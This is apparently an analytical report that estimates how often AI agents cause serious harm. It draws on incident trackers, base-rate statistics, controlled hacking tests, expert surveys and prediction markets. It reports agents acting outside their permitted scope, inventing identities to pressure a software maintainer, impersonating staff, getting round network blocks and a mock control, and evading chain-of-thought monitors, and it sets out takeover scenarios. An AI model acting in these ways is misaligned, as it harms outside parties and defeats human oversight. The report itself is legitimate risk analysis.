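Search methods matter as much. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only those its reviewers thought most interesting. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with each new model) and three from a single OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta also took part in METR's assessment, but none of the 24 came from them. Anthropic has seven times as many of these incidents as OpenAI because it wrote more about them, so the counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often.

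The trackers with the highest counts draw on a much larger and messier pool. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The review identified 698 incidents related to scheming, where an AI system covertly works against its users or developers. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold, so publicity alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But OraCore warns that public transcripts often lack context and that users can provoke strange outputs. Few of these incidents would resemble the break-ins in the first table.

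The people counting incidents also have different interests. Manifold sells protection against rogue agents and benefits if the problem looks large. California wants to win its case, and its count of 80 incidents is an allegation that no court has tested. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, though, so the count may be based on documents the public has not seen.

The collections overlap too little to be added together or used to check one another. For example, METR's breakdown by source has no category that covers the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's four incidents. Converted to yearly rates, the collections range from about 6 incidents (Vienna) to over 4,000 (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience), with Manifold at 47.

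### A base rate for severe failures

In the 3.7 years or so since OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, no publicly reported alignment failure has reached level 3 by killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. If such events happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). This chance is 5 per cent when λ = ln 20 ÷ t, or about 3 ÷ t, which statisticians call the rule of three. For t = 3.7, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 0.81 a year.

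At the bound of 0.81 a year, the chance of at least one level 3 failure in the next twelve months would be 56 per cent, so the bound excludes only risks higher than that. The clean record also barely helps to choose between lower rates. The chance of a clean record so far would be 69 per cent if the true rate were 0.1 a year, and 96 per cent if it were 0.01. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 1.4 to 1.

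Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because few agents were acting on real systems in 2023. If the risk instead doubled every year as companies put more agents to work, the 3.7 years would equal only about 1.3 years at today's level of risk, and the upper bound on today's rate would rise to about 2.25 a year.

Another approach is to estimate the rate of level 3 failures from past incidents, by multiplying the rate of level 2 failures by the share that become severe. The first table, the Hugging Face break-in and the better-documented smaller cases suggest about 15 known level 2 events a year at frontier labs. Manifold's ledger suggests about 50 a year across all companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's data would suggest about 4,000 a year if every incident it tracks counted as level 2, which is surely too many.

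| Level 2 incidents a year | 1 in 100 turns severe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.15 a year | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |

The clean record rules out the figures of 40 and 4. In the first two rows, the chance of a level 3 failure in the next year ranges from 0.15 per cent to 39 per cent, and the incident counts don't show which end is more likely.

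Counting more small incidents helps to estimate the rate of severe ones only if the share that reach level 3 is estimated from other data. None of Manifold's 59 incidents was reported as reaching level 3, so the rule of three puts the share below 3 ÷ 59, or about 5 per cent. Multiplying that by 47 incidents a year gives an upper limit of 2.4 severe events a year. Applying the rule of three directly to the ledger's 15 months with no severe event gives the same limit, because the number of small incidents cancels out.

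One possible source is the distribution of damage. In many kinds of disaster, losses roughly follow a power law, in which the share of events above a threshold is (minimum ÷ threshold)^α, and a smaller α means more extreme events. Suppose a level 2 incident costs at least $100,000. The share that reaches $1 billion is then 1 in 100 if α is 0.5, 1 in 1,000 if α is 0.75, and 1 in 10,000 if α is 1, so a modest change in α covers the full range in the table. Researchers would need the costs of many incidents to estimate α, and neither OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in nor Anthropic's July report gives a cost.

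At 15 a year, by contrast, another level 2 incident within twelve months is practically certain. Even if companies cut the rate by 90 per cent, the chance would still be 78 per cent.

### How the record distorts the rate

Companies decide most of what the public learns about incidents. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Missed or withheld incidents make the known level 2 rate lower than the true rate, though they probably affect the level 3 rate less, since 50 deaths would be hard to hide. People might still fail to trace a disaster to an AI system, especially if the losses were spread over many victims.

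Late discovery also hides incidents. Manifold found a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure. That median covers only incidents that came out, so the true delay is longer, and any count of the last two or three months will be incomplete. Anthropic took about eight months to disclose the January break-in and fourteen to disclose the first visa applications. It found the false police tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The 32-day delay for OpenAI's email scripts may mean companies are getting faster, or the case may just have been easy to report because nothing had happened outside the company.

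Anthropic's searches show how much an incident count depends on the effort put into searching. In its first review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the review had missed, which included the January break-in. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as severe, and a later search for milder behaviour led to the October disclosures. The apparent rise in incidents after July was therefore partly a result of more searching. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and said it saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught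 the break-ins.

The large scan is the best evidence so far that one company has found its serious cases, but it relies on AI reviewers, which may overlook cases where the model's reasoning misleads them. When Anthropic tried its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Similarly, METR reports that none of its 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, but an agent that had done so would be less likely to appear in the collection.

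Yearly rates also combine how often models misbehave with how often they get the chance. Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate was low because the situation was rare. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. As companies run more agents with access to real systems, such situations will come up more often, and the number of incidents could rise even if each new model behaves better than the last.

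The rule of three also assumes that incidents are independent, and these are not. Anthropic's four break-ins took place in seven runs and shared one misconfiguration, so they could count as seven incidents, four or one. The Next Web treats them as a single problem with how companies obtain their tests. OpenAI's 53 image uploads may also share a cause. Clustering makes the rate less certain in both directions, because fixing one fault can prevent a whole group of incidents and a fault in a widely used model could cause many at once.

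Multiplying the level 2 rate by a share assumes that severe failures are small ones that went further. Some might be. Mythos 5's package could have run on 15,000 systems instead of 15 if PyPI's security software had not removed it within about an hour. But Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercises and did not try to evade oversight. A model with a wider aim might cause no small incidents before a large one, and the table would not include its risk.

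## What controlled tests say about how often models overstep

Incident records list failures but rarely show how many times agents did similar work without failing. In a controlled test, the testers know how many runs they started and can search all of them, so they can calculate a failure rate per run. Anthropic's cyber tests had about one break-in per 23,500 runs. Tests by other organisations have produced rates more than a thousand times higher, mainly because they put agents in situations where overstepping was possible and tempting.

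### The July runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI (2026), but it did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

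In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. These were level 2 failures, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

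Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. A standard way to put a 95 per cent interval around such a figure is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, using the Wilson method.

The rate varied widely between models. AISI traced 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with such actions were all Mythos 5 runs.

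| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2 per cent rate therefore depends heavily on which models AISI ran most. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21 per cent.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its run, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 per cent.

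A faulty prompt probably raised the rate, because in some runs it made the task seem impossible to solve without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, but says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI reported on a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, again with the cyber classifiers off. The test took place entirely in simulation, so any failure in it was level 1. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software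 that the target relies on.

If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest equal number that gives both percentages, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the gap.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* argues that independent findings in Astra's system card undercut this result. In those tests, Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission but continued without a human's approval. Socket sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but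 the findings it cites appear in OpenAI's own document.

Both sets of results could be right. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and have the skill to succeed, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra nearly always succeeded. Sol would complete an attack in about 6 per cent of runs and Astra in about 29 per cent, even though they were equally inclined to attack. Completed attacks therefore matter most for forecasting damage, but judging whether alignment training works requires the attempt rate.

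### An impossible task and a real website

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, ran an experiment in October 2026 that went wrong in a similar way to AISI's. It was testing how agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon behave when they cannot succeed. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the company asked 80 agents for the answers to ten nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. In its prompts, Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything. Unlike AISI, it left the model provider's built-in safeguards on.

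AndreyEx (2026) reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator credentials and private evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy and a "hotline" through which agents could write to its staff. Within three hours it had received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

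The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised that the site was a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it. When the researchers blocked the addresses the agents had used, one agent found another address. Epoch AI, which owns the site, agreed to take part in further live tests from 26 October, so contacts after that date had its consent. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms that agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Epoch AI could not independently verify which model was involved.

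This experiment doesn't give a usable rate per run. Dividing the 40 agents by 80 would be misleading because the researchers kept changing the conditions and the agents shared techniques through a software cache, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The number of requests measures the agents' persistence, since a single agent can send thousands.

The count was clearer in a later stage, when Trajectory Labs moved the agents to an environment with no internet and gave them a mock control that appeared to block network access. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Three runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the true rate were only 37 per cent, agents would disable the control in all three runs about 5 per cent of the time.

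The experiment is still useful evidence that agents can overstep even when a provider's ordinary safeguards are on and nobody has assigned them to hack. It is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the order never to give up. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted running tests without the affected organisation's consent and relying too much on the model's built-in protections. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

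### Why a test rate is not a forecast

Multiplying a test rate by the number of runs in everyday use gives a figure far higher than anything the incident records suggest. If one company's customers started a million agent runs a day, for example, a rate of 8.2 per cent would mean that agents overstepped 82,000 times a day, or about 30 million times a year.

The multiplication leaves out several factors. A fuller version is:

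severe failures a year = N × s × p × g × h

- N is the number of runs a year.
- s is the share of runs that put the agent in a situation like the test.
- p is the rate of overstepping per run in that situation, without safeguards.
- g is the fraction of that rate that remains with normal safeguards on.
- h is the share of violations that reach level 3.

AISI's result estimates p. In everyday use s is probably small, because an agent editing a spreadsheet, for example, usually has a permitted way to finish. Testers choose tasks that provoke the behaviour. Trajectory Labs' agents had no permitted way to finish, and some of AISI's agents concluded that they had none.

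The best evidence on g comes from OpenAI's measurements on ExploitGym tasks after the Hugging Face break-in. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and harness (the software that connects the model to tools). A hundredfold reduction would lower AISI's 8.2 per cent to about 1 run in 1,200.

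That calculation is only a rough guide. The reduction applies to OpenAI's models on one set of tasks, and the word "can" suggests that it was not always so large. But the reduction reflects only the system prompt and harness. OpenAI's automated review of agents' actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous steps in the July attack, so the full set of production safeguards may achieve a larger reduction.

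The production figure also may not hold inside the labs. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed safeguards internally. For internal runs without safeguards, g could be close to 1. A forecaster should therefore estimate internal and customer runs separately. Customers account for far more runs, but the July break-in came from an internal one.

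AISI's data barely constrain h, the share of such actions that do serious harm. None of the 19 actions did, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 16 per cent. That bound is too low, because the rule assumes independent actions and most of these came from a single agent's campaign. AISI also warns that several of the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

Suppose N is 365 million, p is 8.2 per cent and g is 1 in 100. If s and h are both 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 30 violations and 0.003 severe failures a year. If s is 1 in 100 and h is 1 in 1,000, it gives about 3,000 violations and three severe failures a year, which is too many to be consistent with the clean record since 2023. Both calculations use the same test result, so the thousandfold difference in severe failures comes entirely from s and h, which the test did not measure.

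### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results will understate how often they overstep elsewhere. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's October 2026 review of Google's safety report on that model, describes its evaluation awareness as "much higher", with evidence in both directions on how much this affects the results. In one case Argon rejected an act of sabotage in its reasoning because the act would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. A model that holds back for that reason might not do so when it thinks nobody is studying it.

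How large this bias could be depends on how often models recognise tests. If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never oversteps in those, all the observed violations come from the other 10 per cent, and the rate when the model believes a situation is real is ten times the measured rate. If it recognises 99 per cent, the rate is a hundred times the measured one, enough to cancel a hundredfold benefit from safeguards if that benefit had been measured only in the production set-up.

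Recognition is hard to measure. Researchers can look for signs of it in a model's written reasoning, but thezvi notes that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive to, although doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. OpenAI likewise concluded from its tests of Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

In hacking exercises the bias can also run the other way, because an agent that mistakes a real company for a fictional target may attack it more freely than if it knew the truth. AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 attack, the model stopped only once it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Recognising an artificial environment doesn't always lead to restraint either. Some agents at Trajectory Labs noticed that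 the website was a copy and went to find the original.

AISI tested its agents in openly labelled hacking exercises, which is more likely to have raised its rates than lowered them. The favourable results that companies report from alignment tests are more likely to understate how often models overstep, because the model may have worked out which answer the testers hoped to see.

### Which parts of a forecast tests can inform

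Tests can help estimate p and g, and how both change from one model to the next if testers keep the task the same. These estimates are valuable for forecasting level 2 failures only when combined with the number of runs. If better training and safeguards cut the rate of violations per run to a fifth, but companies run ten times as many agents, the number of violations still doubles.

More realistic tests could also reduce the uncertainty about s. OpenAI has run a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Tasks taken from real work contain about as many provocations as real work does, and a model is probably less likely to recognise them as a test. But even if a sample of that size contained no violations, it would rule out only rates above about 1 in 18,000. At a million runs a day, there could still be as many as 55 violations a day.

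For level 3 failures, tests can mainly show whether models are able and inclined to take steps that might lead to one. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to behave that way. This behaviour had therefore appeared by July 2026. How soon a level 3 failure follows depends on how much access companies give their agents and how well the people and systems those agents act on defend themselves.

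## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and markets

Neither incident records nor controlled tests measure how often an agent's violation leads to mass harm, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In mid-2026, surveyed experts put the annual risk of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at roughly 4 per cent. Users of prediction platforms had earlier put the annual risk of a disaster with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage at about 25 per cent. Both figures include many events that would not be alignment failures.

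### The LEAP survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The wave closed a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the forecasts do not reflect it.

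Survey respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the general public. The survey's death threshold matches level 3 on the four-level scale, but its financial threshold is a hundred times higher, so an AI-driven blackout that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would not count in the survey.

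Assuming the event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' 62 per cent probability that it ever happens gives unconditional chances of about 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. The equivalent calculation for superforecasters gives about 18 and 35 per cent.

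These products are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts put the overall chance of the event at 20, 62 and 90 per cent, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens at all, at 50, 25 and 10 per cent. The medians are 62 and 25 per cent, which multiply to about 16 per cent. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives about 10, 16 and 9 per cent, and the median of those is 10 per cent.

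### Prediction platforms

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can make forecasts. Metaculus pools its users' probabilities, while Manifold is a market where people bet play money. Manifold is a different company from Manifold Security, which counts incidents. All the forecasts below date from before July 2026, so they were made before the break-in.

In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80 per cent chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, up from 75 per cent in Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. They gave a 40 per cent chance of one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, up from 25 per cent. Only 141 people had answered the first question and 41 the second.

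Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million in losses, so 100 deaths would reach its threshold. In October 2025 its traders put the chance of such an incident at 25 per cent by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030.

The prediction market whose question comes closest to describing an alignment failure is Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers incidents in 2026 that cause over $100 million in damage. Its probability was 25 per cent in May 2026, when 26 people had traded. OpenAI has given no figure for the damage at Hugging Face, so it is hard to say whether that break-in qualifies. In April, another Manifold market, with only seven traders, gave a 21 per cent chance that a company worth over $10 billion would be seriously damaged during 2026 by an AI agent that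 its own staff had started for some other purpose.

Forecasters are almost certain that the least severe kind of failure will occur. *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026), a presentation on the website of Hawaii's labour department, shows a community forecast of a 99 per cent chance that an AI system will scam someone before 2030 without being explicitly told to.

### Converting probabilities to yearly rates

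A 71 per cent chance by 2030 and a 62 per cent chance by 2050 look similar, but the first describes a much more dangerous world. Converting both to hazard rates makes them comparable. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate λ is constant, as in the base-rate calculation from incidents, a forecast of probability p over T years implies:

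λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

For the LEAP experts, p is 0.62 and T is the 24.6 years from June 2026 to the end of 2050, so the rate is 0.97 ÷ 24.6, or about 4 per cent a year. For the Manifold market on $1 billion incidents, p is 0.71 and T is 5.2 years, so the rate is 1.24 ÷ 5.2, or about 24 per cent a year.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Years | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, general public | 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | 35% | 24.6 | 1.8% |
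| LEAP, experts | The same | 62% | 24.6 | 3.9% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | The same | 70% | 24.6 | 4.9% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | 40% | 6.2 | 8% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion by 2030 | 71% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | 80% | 6.2 | 26% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Loss of control, $100 million in 2026 | 25% | 0.63 | 46% |

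The Manifold rate for $1 billion incidents is about six times the LEAP experts' rate. Part of the gap comes from the financial threshold, since far more disasters cost $1 billion than $100 billion. The two Metaculus questions give a rough estimate of this effect. Raising the thresholds from $1 billion to $200 billion and from 100 deaths to 1,000 cut the implied rate to about a third. If the same factor applies here, at least a twofold gap remains, probably because the two groups of forecasters differ. People who choose to bet on AI disasters may worry about them more than a recruited panel does.

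The formula assumes a constant rate, which few forecasters believe in. The experts' answers on timing imply about 3 per cent a year until the end of 2031, 5 per cent from 2032 to 2035 and 4 per cent after that. These rates vary surprisingly little for a technology that companies are deploying so quickly. One explanation is that experts are unsure whether the risk is high or low. If it is high, the event will probably come early, so the rate after 2035 mostly reflects the possibility that the risk is low.

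The yearly figures on Manifold are less smooth. They imply a rate of 31 per cent for 2027, 18 per cent for 2028 and 27 per cent for 2030. The dip in 2028 is probably because only 71 people had traded, as there is no obvious reason for that year to be safer than those around it.

### How much of the forecast risk is misalignment

LEAP respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems were the next most common answer, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most infrastructure errors would be ordinary malfunctions. A cyberattack could be misuse or, like the one on Hugging Face, an alignment failure.

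The Manifold question on $1 billion incidents is just as broad. Its examples include the crash of an aircraft flown by AI, the collapse of a building designed by AI, and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. It also counts misuse in which a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* adds up deaths from self-driving cars over many years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

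The Metaculus criteria are narrower, requiring that the AI behave unexpectedly and that the disaster not result from a person's orders or from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. They exclude misuse but not ordinary malfunctions, and they could also exclude real alignment failures. OpenAI's staff let the July test continue after a security alert, so even if the break-in had cost $1 billion, someone could have argued that negligence disqualified it.

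Misuse alone could easily cross the level 3 threshold. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) covers a study of AI-enabled terrorism that uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study, expects such an attack to rely on a poorly safeguarded commercial model or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

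Some surveys combine the causes in a single category. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, or about 5 per cent a year. According to PPC Land, this category covers harm from malicious people, AI systems pursuing misaligned goals and unintended failures. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last criterion is so vague that people could disagree for years about whether such impacts had happened.

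The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, since one event could count under several headings, but the result still suggests that respondents either set a low threshold for catastrophe or did not check their answers for consistency.

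A forecast about misalignment may cover more than alignment failures. FutureSearch's automated forecast, *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals*, gives a 59 per cent chance of systemic damage by 2046, but its definition includes deliberate misuse at scale and the use of AI to concentrate power.

Estimating the chance of an alignment failure requires assuming what share of the risk comes from misalignment. If that share is a, the hazard rate falls from λ to aλ, and the probability falls from p to 1 − (1 − p)^a. The table uses three assumed shares.

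| Forecast | All causes | 10% misalignment | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2031 | 16% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| LEAP experts, by 2035 | 31% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| LEAP experts, by 2050 | 62% | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Manifold, $1 billion by 2030 | 71% | 12% | 27% | 46% |
| Metaculus, $1 billion before 2032 | 80% | 15% | 33% | 55% |

A share of 25 per cent seems a reasonable guess. The LEAP respondents probably had mostly infrastructure errors and deliberate attacks in mind, but the July break-in makes it hard to argue for a share close to zero. At 25 per cent, the experts' forecast comes to about 1 per cent a year and Manifold's to about 6 per cent. Both are well below 0.81 a year, the upper bound based on the clean record since 2023.

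The experts' 1 per cent is too low for level 3, because their question left out disasters that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and killed fewer than 50 people. The forecasts on the Metaculus questions differ by a factor of three, and scaling up the experts' figure by the same factor would give about 3 per cent a year. The figure for frontier labs is lower, because some of these failures would involve AI systems built by other developers.

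### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

LEAP's experts also answered a question about a far larger event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

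The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures and compares them with forecasts that four frontier AI models made on 10 September 2026. The model forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median of the models' answers.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
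| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. Its figures for 2050 and 2100 fit that description, but by 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one. Experts who explained their forecasts agreed that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

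The experts' 2 per cent chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 works out to about 0.08 per cent a year. That is roughly a fiftieth of their rate for a deadly AI accident, which they consider more likely than not. In the rapid scenario they attribute about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI, compared with about 30 per cent in the slow one.

AIRO is among the few numerical forecasts made after the break-in, but its forecasters are different from LEAP's, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the break-in changed anyone's mind. The models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is a reason to take the dashboard seriously. However, a benchmark can score only resolved questions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting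 catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

The dashboard's models estimate a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months and a 0.47 per cent chance by 2030, which implies a yearly rate after September 2027 about 14 times the rate before it. The increase may reflect forecasts of very rapid capability growth, or the models may be bad at estimating very small probabilities. When each model assumed faster capability progress over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

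*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) offers similar evidence. The risks it covers include malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI, and accidents at careless organisations, so its 10 per cent covers more than misalignment. Language models are also trained on text in which many people quote that figure, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

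Older forecasts of a million deaths are higher than LEAP's, partly because their threshold is lower. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade, or about 1 per cent a year. Individual forecasters' answers ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. One forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), a 70 per cent chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 per cent, and includes deaths in wars fought with AI.

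Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* is more directly about misalignment, because it excludes deaths that result from human decisions. In February 2026, traders put the probability at 3 per cent before 2030 and 36 per cent by 2050. The market had only eight traders, so these figures reflect little more than their individual opinions.

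None of these figures is a forecast of level 4. People could lose control of AI irreversibly without mass deaths, and a tenth of humanity could die in an AI-assisted war that people started and could have stopped.

### Predictions by individuals since July

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, wrote at the end of August 2026 that frontier agents would likely be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She also thought the break-in was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months, and she later expanded her explanation.

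Her forecast covers only the first step of a longer sequence, when agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. In the later steps, they weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. The company hands the agents more and more of its work until they control how it develops future AI. Only then, when governments and militaries may depend on that AI, could the agents seize physical power.

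Cotra's forecast is also about what agents will be able to do, not what they will try to do. She thought another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness like the one she saw in July could lead agents to attempt a lasting rogue deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents have a 70 per cent chance of gaining the ability, a 30 per cent chance of trying if they gain it, a 50 per cent chance of avoiding detection if they try, and a 20 per cent chance of getting from there to a takeover. A takeover then has about a 2 per cent chance of happening, even though the ability is likely.

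In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warns that AI models acting together beyond human control might try to topple a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He argues that the July break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles.

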